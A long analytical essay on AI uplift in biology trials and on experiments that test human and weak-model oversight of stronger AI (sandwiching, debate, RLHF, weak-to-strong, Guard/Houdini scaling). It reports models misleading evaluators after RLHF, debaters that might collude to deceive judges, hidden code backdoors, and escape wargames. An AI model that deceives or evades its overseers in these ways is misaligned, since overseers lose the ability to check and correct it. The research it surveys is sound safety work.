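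The impression is probably at least partly correct. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices knew very little and still improved greatly on questions with known answers.

When chemists tested Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic found in June 2026 that users with more expertise and more skill at prompting got more out of the model. The model could still help most where people know least. Suppose it raises an outsider's score from 30 to 60 and a specialist's from 80 to 90. The outsider gains more, but the specialist still gets the better result, and only the specialist succeeds at a task that requires a score of 85.

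Users also bring their own errors to the model. In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and noted cases where the model developed a participant's unworkable idea without objecting. Outside testers of Mythos 5 found that it often detected scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. In such cases the model may have had the knowledge to prevent the user's mistake, but the user did not benefit from it.

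### Generalists against specialists

The result of an exercise with Mythos 5 is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that specialists gain more. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and two of them were world-leading experts on the crop disease in question. The other three were microbiologists without that specialty.

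Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The order of the pairs could be due to chance. If the biologist's specialty made no difference, generalists would take the top two places in one in five such exercises. The result is therefore weak evidence that generalists do better, though it counts against a large advantage for specialists.

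Every pair included a language-model expert, so the exercise cannot show how the biologists would have done without one. Such an expert might know to have the model criticise its own plan, or to ask the same question in separate conversations and compare the answers, which would make up for some of the specialist knowledge a generalist lacks. The generalists also had PhDs in biology and could presumably read the scientific literature, so their success is weak evidence of how novices would do.

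Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not directly assess whether they would work. The graders could judge only the documents, so a plan with a flaw they missed would score as well as a sound one. Specialists got no credit for avoiding mistakes that the graders would have overlooked.

In a separate trial with Mythos 5, five teams planned a hypothetical biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an expert in practical operations and an experienced user of language models. Every plan had critical gaps, so having a language-model expert on the team was not enough to produce a sound plan.

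Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results for two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. The specialist pairs scored marginally higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure.

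Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. In its view, specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot minor technical points and suggest alternatives. For example, they noticed a trade-off, not mentioned in the model's output, between parts of a design. Expert checking clearly helped here, but judging by the scores, it did not help much.

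Eleven pairs are too few to measure the advantage precisely. The two exercises suggest that a biologist from a neighbouring field can write a plan nearly as good as a specialist's, at least with a strong model and a skilled partner. This fits Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some training may benefit most.

### Whether experts or novices matter more

Some people who write about biosecurity argue that researchers should worry more about AI helping trained people. They say these people may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge and will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. If regulators wait until novices succeed in trials, the same AI abilities may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. Some past attackers had relevant training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a biological weapons programme, included members with graduate degrees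 in biology and chemistry. The likely sender of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was a senior biodefence researcher.

The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale. That would be about 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The trained group would then produce as many successful attacks only if each trained attacker were about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

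The step model shows when a difference this large is possible. If an AI gets 80% of steps right, an expert who repairs four in five of its errors is nearly 1,500 times as likely to complete forty steps as a novice who repairs none. If the AI gets 95% of steps right, the expert is only about five times as likely to complete them. On these assumptions, experts can matter as much as novices while models make many mistakes on long tasks, but novices become the greater concern as models improve.

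The calculation leaves out practical skill. Including it would increase the expert's advantage. The calculation also compares chances of success rather than uplift. Some experts might succeed without AI, so a model adds less risk when they use it than their success rate suggests.

Experts are also harder to study than beginners because their knowledge varies more. One may be three years out of a biology PhD, while another is a professor with twenty years in virology. Researchers could deal with this by having every expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and then comparing each person's two results.

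### Mistakes that take expertise to catch

The kind of error a model makes can change within a few months. In June 2026, testers of Mythos 5 still listed invented citations among its faults. By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations but occasionally misrepresented the findings of earlier research.

A novice can usually check whether a paper exists by searching for its title, but has to read and understand the paper to check whether a model has misstated its conclusion. Anthropic writes that catching and correcting these errors requires familiarity with the field. A novice therefore gets more reliable references than before, but can do less about the errors that remain.

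*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* would lead us to expect this change if reviewers noticed the invented citations but missed the misstatements. However, the misstatements may have been there all along, and Anthropic does not report how often either error occurred.

Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to recalculate them. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 still found figures that turned out to be guesses, and others that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

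Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while other users carried the errors forward. This observation supports the claim that people's ability to check AI output limits what they gain from it more directly than anything else Anthropic reports about these trials. But Anthropic gives no numbers for it, and knowing how to challenge a model may depend on experience with AI as well as knowledge of biology.

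Challenging the model often worked. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles, but it readily revised the plans when users objected. Even a user who cannot find an error might therefore get a better plan by asking what could go wrong. But a model that revises its plans so readily may also abandon a sound one when an ill-informed user objects.

Asking good questions also mattered. Anthropic had some of its science and engineering fellows use Mythos 5.1 to try to design a dangerous biological agent, and their plans were only marginally feasible. They said the model criticized weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, so it did some of the checking for them. But they had to draw on their own knowledge of the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers.

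### Missed errors as a reason for reassurance

Anthropic relies on some of these weaknesses when it decides how dangerous a model is. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having this ability and uses safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

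Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold. It gave four main reasons: the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, misjudges technical details and tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. The last reason depends on users' ability to verify the model's work. A team that uses the model because it has no expert also has nobody to catch those mistakes, which helps protect the public in this case, although the same mistakes would be a danger to someone overseeing the model.

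The decision about Mythos 5 had been closer. Anthropic judged that model to be near the higher threshold, and cited the success of the generalist pairs as some of the strongest evidence that the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

The reassurance is weaker if checking takes less expertise than inventing. The higher threshold concerns the knowledge of a few world-leading specialists, but many more people know a field well enough to notice that a model has misstated a paper. A well-funded team that could not recruit a leading specialist might still find an ordinary one to check the model's work. The crop exercises suggest that even a biologist from outside the specialty might be enough to produce a good plan on paper.

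Outside reviewers who agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 still objected to how much it depended on a few experts' opinions. In chemistry, two experts rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The reviewers also wanted an independent group to check the biological and chemical risk assessment. As far as they could tell, Anthropic had not arranged such a check.

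The experts tested an earlier version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model but suspects they were somewhat more pronounced in the earlier one, so it is modestly less confident in the assessment. Better prompts and software tools also reduced some of the weaknesses, so a skilled team might encounter fewer of them than the testers did.

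Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, raise a related objection that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for an attack. Their argument concerns practical skill rather than the ability to check AI output, but a determined person may be able to overcome either limit.

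Anthropic doesn't rely on users' limits alone. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the newest model in the series, explains that only vetted organisations have access because the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity could also do harm. But safeguards can lapse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that the company disclosed in August 2026. When filters are off, public safety depends more on the model making mistakes and users failing to catch them.

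## Experiments with human overseers

Researchers can study oversight by giving non-experts an unreliable model and comparing their answers with those of experts. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, known as sandwiching, in 2021. The name comes from the model's ability, which should lie between that of most people and that of experts. The experts are not allowed to help the non-experts and only mark the results at the end.

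Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated or wrong material. People with no medical training try to make it give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature, and doctors then judge how well they did. If the advice still contains errors, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method reliable enough to use where no expert could check the results.

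### People who questioned a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. They used published answer keys instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of tests ranging from school subjects to professional qualifications. The other group took QuALITY, a reading test, and had five minutes per question to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which is too little time to read it. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

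| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, average | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored much higher than the model alone and much higher than they had without it. But each column covers only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group. These two people had scored 84% and 89% without the model, so they knew too much to count as the non-experts the design requires, but excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

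Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers don't get this feedback. Participants could not reliably tell when they were wrong. Their combined votes reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong.

To check the model's answers to the story questions, participants said they asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for that quotation, which takes no expertise. On the exam questions, they had no text to search and could not use the web. Some described asking the model whether each option was true or false, in a new conversation each time, and looking for inconsistencies.

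### How much came from what people already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, doubt that this questioning explains the gain on the exam questions. They reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

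A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions, and guesses when unsure, knows about 43% of the answers. If they copied the model on the remaining questions, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%. The participants scored 75%. The calculation probably overestimates the score slightly, because questions that people can't answer are likely to be harder for the model too. Still, it shows that a gain of this size is possible without any checking.

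The number of messages is weaker evidence. People ask more when a question is hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if asking more helped. On the story questions, where nobody could have known the answers beforehand, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. The gain on those questions may well have come from checking quotations.

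If people mostly contribute their own knowledge, their contribution will shrink as models learn more. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the person in the calculation would score about 94%, 4 points better than the model alone instead of 18. The real advantage would probably be even smaller, since a model that good would already know most of what the person knows. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, makes this point about the 2022 result.

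### Confidence that grew with research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model's direct answers. Half of them had first read two AI-written arguments, one for each option. This group scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference.

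The model's direct answers were wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right. But they also got about 100 of the 576 cases that the model had answered correctly wrong, so they lost more right answers than they gained. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer from them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

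Participants who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that reading the opposing argument can help people resist a wrong answer even when their overall score barely changes.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each, they stated how likely they thought each option was, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The instructions described the AI's answers as correct most of the time, but not always. Half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions of what to look up to test the answer.

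| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| Freelancers who also had suggestions for checking | 73% |
| Ten people with web research only | 73% |

The AI provided no measurable uplift by the standard of the misuse trials, and the people did not measurably improve on the model, which is what oversight research tests.

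The research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. If they had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average, though it could still have risen in some cases. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. Such evidence is easy to find because a wrong AI answer usually contains many true statements. Suppose an AI correctly defines hearsay and lists the exceptions, but then applies the wrong one. A person who looks up the definition and the list will find both correct, and may conclude that the answer is too. One participant, whose research seemed to support the AI's wrong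 answer, reported seeing "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

Other participants knowingly deferred to the AI. One found a legal question too difficult and had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Both people ended up with the wrong answer, but the second knew that the research had not settled the question. An overseer who mistakes confirmation of the AI's answer for a check on it is more dangerous, because they will report that they have verified the work.

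This experiment isolates checking better than most. Everyone in a group saw the same AI answers, so skill at questioning the AI made no difference, and there was no practical work in which participants could make mistakes. With only two options, anyone who recognised a wrong answer would also know the right one, so perfect checkers would have scored 100% instead of about 74%. Participants' ability to check therefore limited their scores. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and people may check better in other subjects.

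When GPT-4 had got a question wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for checking the answer were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. Later participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong ones.

Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of those who saw the AI's answers clustered much more closely around the AI's own score. Some non-experts can evidently find most of the answers in 20 minutes. Seeing an AI's answer first may stop them from doing so, but ten people are too few to establish this.

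### Two advisers who disagree

Debate between two advisers should in theory make errors easier for a judge to find. The first experiments to test this with human judges used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a long story and chose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts a writer had picked to support each answer, and some saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts improved the crowdworkers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

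One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, extended the time to five minutes and kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had only the story and the extracts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

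Judges in both experiments could look at the story, so they could often check claims themselves, and reading arguments used up some of their time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the story. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine, and could ask questions and decide when to stop. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and most belonged to New York University's debating team.

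Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. Judges relying on one adviser most often made mistakes because they failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opposing debater could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

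When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right more often in those cases than when it argued for the right answer.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most likely to persuade. They trained 30 judges, kept 21, and hid the stories from them. These judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. People who can read the whole story score at least 89% on such questions, so debate nearly made up for not seeing the story.

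In tests with AI judges that knew less than their advisers, Khan and colleagues found that a more persuasive single adviser misled judges more often, but more persuasive debaters led them to the truth more often. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% with a single adviser, though each change could be due to chance.

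The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also had a useful sense of when they might be wrong. They made about two thirds of their judgements with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could use such a threshold to decide which questions to pass to an expert. But confidence is not always a safe guide. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

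Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate by asking questions or only read it afterwards, so poor questioning is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. The most common cause of error in debates was weak arguments by the debater defending the right answer.

### Missing a story is different from missing expertise

Experimenters hide a story from the judge, who then lacks information but has all the skill needed to use it. In one question from Parrish and colleagues' data, the judge must decide what an alien spaceship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The ship's words, "My masters will be displeased", are easy to understand, and the honest writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, since the opponent could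 quote the passage if it did.

Two AIs might disagree about whether a laboratory result shows that a treatment works, and one might quote a table from a published study. Even if the quotation is accurate, an untrained judge can't tell whether the study had a suitable comparison group or whether other research contradicts it. Hiding a story from the judge does not reproduce this difficulty. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges differed from the debaters only in access to information, and that without quotations guaranteed to be genuine, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

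Using fiction also keeps judges' prior opinions out of the experiment, because they have none about the plot of a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. GPT-4o cited scientific sources and either argued both sides or served as a single adviser that was wrong about half of the time.

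| Experiment | What judges lacked | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time to read the story | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
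| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of the research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

Debate again beat a single adviser by about 10 points, but its advantage over no advice was much smaller. From a similar starting point, Khan and colleagues' judges improved by 28 points on hidden stories, while Rahman and colleagues' judges improved by only 7 on real scientific claims. Khan and colleagues had more carefully selected judges and more persuasive debaters, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is what we would expect if debate works best when the judge can evaluate the evidence directly.

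In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about half of the sessions where a single adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views did so 60% of the time. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds 75% of the time, so they were not following the adviser blindly. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views (71% against 56%). Among sceptical judges, the advantage was smaller (69% against 64%) and could be due to chance.

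All these comparisons favor debate in one respect, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half of the time and a judge who trusts it does badly. Current models are much more accurate than that on most questions. A more demanding comparison would let the adviser argue for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues used such an adviser, and they knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model advising in this way. Advisers that argue for assigned answers are still a useful stand-in for an AI that is trying to mislead its overseer, since the judge cannot rely on the usual accuracy of such an AI.

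### Training that wins approval

Human judgement also shapes the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. Wen and colleagues trained small models with versions of this method and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

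Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, judged answers about long stories, with access to the story but only three minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write their own tests and run the code. After the model's training, the evaluators approved more answers in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

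| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: ratings of similar answers | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Stories: general ratings of chatbots | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

The programming result is striking because tests are normally a good substitute for expertise. Before the training, a wrong program usually failed the first test that an evaluator tried. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one case, an evaluator accepted the trained model's program as correct even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. They spent slightly longer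 evaluating its programs and made more mistakes.

For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using human ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program. The model therefore learned to satisfy roughly the checks its evaluators would make.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce such tricks, which casts doubt on how much the results reveal about ordinary training. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but dispute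 that these experiments demonstrate it.

The criticism concerns how the models learned to be convincing and does not address how easily they convinced people. Even before the disputed training, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers, although they could read the story or run the program. For the stories, lack of time probably explains much of this, since people with no time limit had agreed on the right answers. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled evaluators would have accepted fewer wrong answers.

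### How the judges compare with novices in uplift trials

The judges in these experiments had an easier task than the novices in the biology trials, and often had more help with it.

| Participants | What they had to judge | What they could use to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates | Which of two answers about a hidden story was right | An opposing AI and guaranteed quotations |
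| Students in Wen and colleagues' study | Whether a program worked | Their own tests, for ten minutes |
| Freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment | Which of two answers in an unfamiliar field was right | The web, for about 20 minutes |
| Novices in Zhang and colleagues' written biology tests | Which of four to ten statements were true | The web and several AI models, for up to 90 minutes |
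| Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial | Which methods and materials would work | The web, videos, several AI models and the results of their own attempts over eight weeks |

Unlike a judge choosing between two options, the laboratory novices had no guarantee that one of their options was right. They had far more time than the judges and could learn from failure, but a failed attempt did not show which part of the plan was wrong, whereas a debate opponent's role is to point out such errors.

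Zhang and colleagues' novices could compare several models, but this only partly resembled a debate because no model had the job of finding fault with another's answer. When all the models agreed, nobody argued the other side. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment suggests that an opposing argument might help most when the model is wrong.

The two kinds of study also define success differently. Zhang and colleagues' novices gained a great deal from AI, but they would have failed as overseers because they often scored below the models working alone. The judges came closest to catching a model's errors when they could read the decisive evidence themselves.

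## Experiments in which a weaker model is the overseer

Researchers cannot control the gap in ability between a human judge and an AI, and recruiting enough people to study gaps of several sizes is slow and expensive. Many therefore use a weaker model as the judge. The same small model can oversee a slightly better model and then a much better one on thousands of questions with known answers, which lets researchers measure how oversight gets worse as the gap widens.

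### Learning from a worse teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what a capable model learns when its only teacher is a weaker model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do without the small model's mistakes.

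Their measure is the share of the performance gap between the teacher and a perfectly taught model that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60%, the perfectly taught model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would recover nothing.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 was trained by a teacher only as good as GPT-2, a model four years older. It typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. But without that reward, it recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like a human rater's work.

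The large model probably did better because it could already partly do the tasks, and the labels mainly indicated which one to do. An overseer who makes many mistakes may therefore still be able to train a model to do good work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, adds that training for too long on weak labels can make the stronger model learn the weaker one's errors.

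An overseer would find it hard to know whether this had worked. Burns and colleagues could measure the recovered gap only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, an overseer can see that the student sometimes disagrees with its teacher, but not which of them is right. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may copy human errors more readily than today's models copy a small model's errors. The models they tested had probably read many examples of people doing similar tasks, and no such examples would exist for work beyond human ability.

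### Weak judges and different kinds of question

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges instead of teachers. They used nine sets of 128 questions, each with two possible answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments, and it and three other models acted as judges. A judge answered directly, read a debate, or, in a setup called consultancy, questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

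Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, as human judges had in most earlier experiments. Whether debate beat answering directly depended on what the judge lacked:

| Judge | Judge could not see the source text | Judge had the same information as the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (P = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (P = 0.1) |
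| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The right-hand column covers written questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. It better represents an overseer who has all the evidence but lacks skill, and it shows little benefit from debate. Even on the questions where the source text was hidden, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the text. The weakest judge gained nothing from debate on either kind of question, so a judge may need a certain level of ability to benefit from the debaters' criticism of each other.

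A judge who lacks skill can be told where a mistake is and still not recognise it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest judge got a logic question wrong, and in 11 of them the judge's own faulty reasoning caused the error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judge could not read, by contrast, errors came mostly from weak arguments for the right answer.

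Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning over the better reasoning they were shown. Zhou's judge improved greatly when it produced its own answer first, but it was judging school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. On the written questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the adviser chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

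A hypothetical example shows why an overseer might accept this trade. Suppose 84 of every 100 answers are right, and a judge with a single adviser accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. With debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 77% to 75%, but the judge approves 8 wrong answers instead of about 14. Debate replaces some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is worthwhile if approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

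### How fast oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to plot the decline directly. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the model that tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

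Each model also has a general rating from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues plotted skill in each role against this rating. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is good enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line and level off once the model plays perfectly.

In their debate game, the judge is the Guard. On the main set of questions, the debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability, while the judges' ratings rose. Suppose that a judge as capable as the debaters is rated 172 points above them at debate, and that this lead shrinks by 0.4 points for every point the judge falls behind in general rating. These two numbers are invented so that the curve ends near the published result. With no gap in general rating, the judge is right 73% of the time. When it is 200 points behind, its lead at debate is 92 points and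 it is right 63% of the time. When it is 400 points behind, its lead is 12 points and it is right 52% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
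| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but at this capability gap it adds almost nothing to the 50% accuracy a judge would get by guessing between two answers. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart.

A flat line for the debaters is encouraging because, in practice, the gap between models and human overseers will widen mainly as models improve while people stay much the same. If better debaters are no harder to judge, accuracy depends on the judge's own ability and need not fall as the models improve. But this assumes that both debaters really compete, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

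In the game of hiding faults in code, models' skill at writing faults improved faster with general ability than their skill at finding them. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. Most of the faults would have been obvious to a human reader, so the game is weak evidence of how well people would catch carefully hidden ones.

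Given the success rates in the table, overseers could work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and the rules give the Guard a 400-point advantage. An overseer 800 points behind the strongest model would succeed 9% of the time if it checked that model directly. With one model in between, each check would succeed 50% of the time, and both would succeed 25% of the time. Four smaller steps would raise this to 33%, but five would do slightly worse because every check must succeed, as in the step model. Where the game strongly favours the Houdini, a chain doesn't help.

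### Judging research that nobody has done yet

All these experiments use questions with known answers. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to test, because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experienced AI safety researchers' opinions as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one was better and had scored it at least two points higher out of five.

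The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and nearly all the scores were consistent with guessing. These included the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models at carrying out long tasks.

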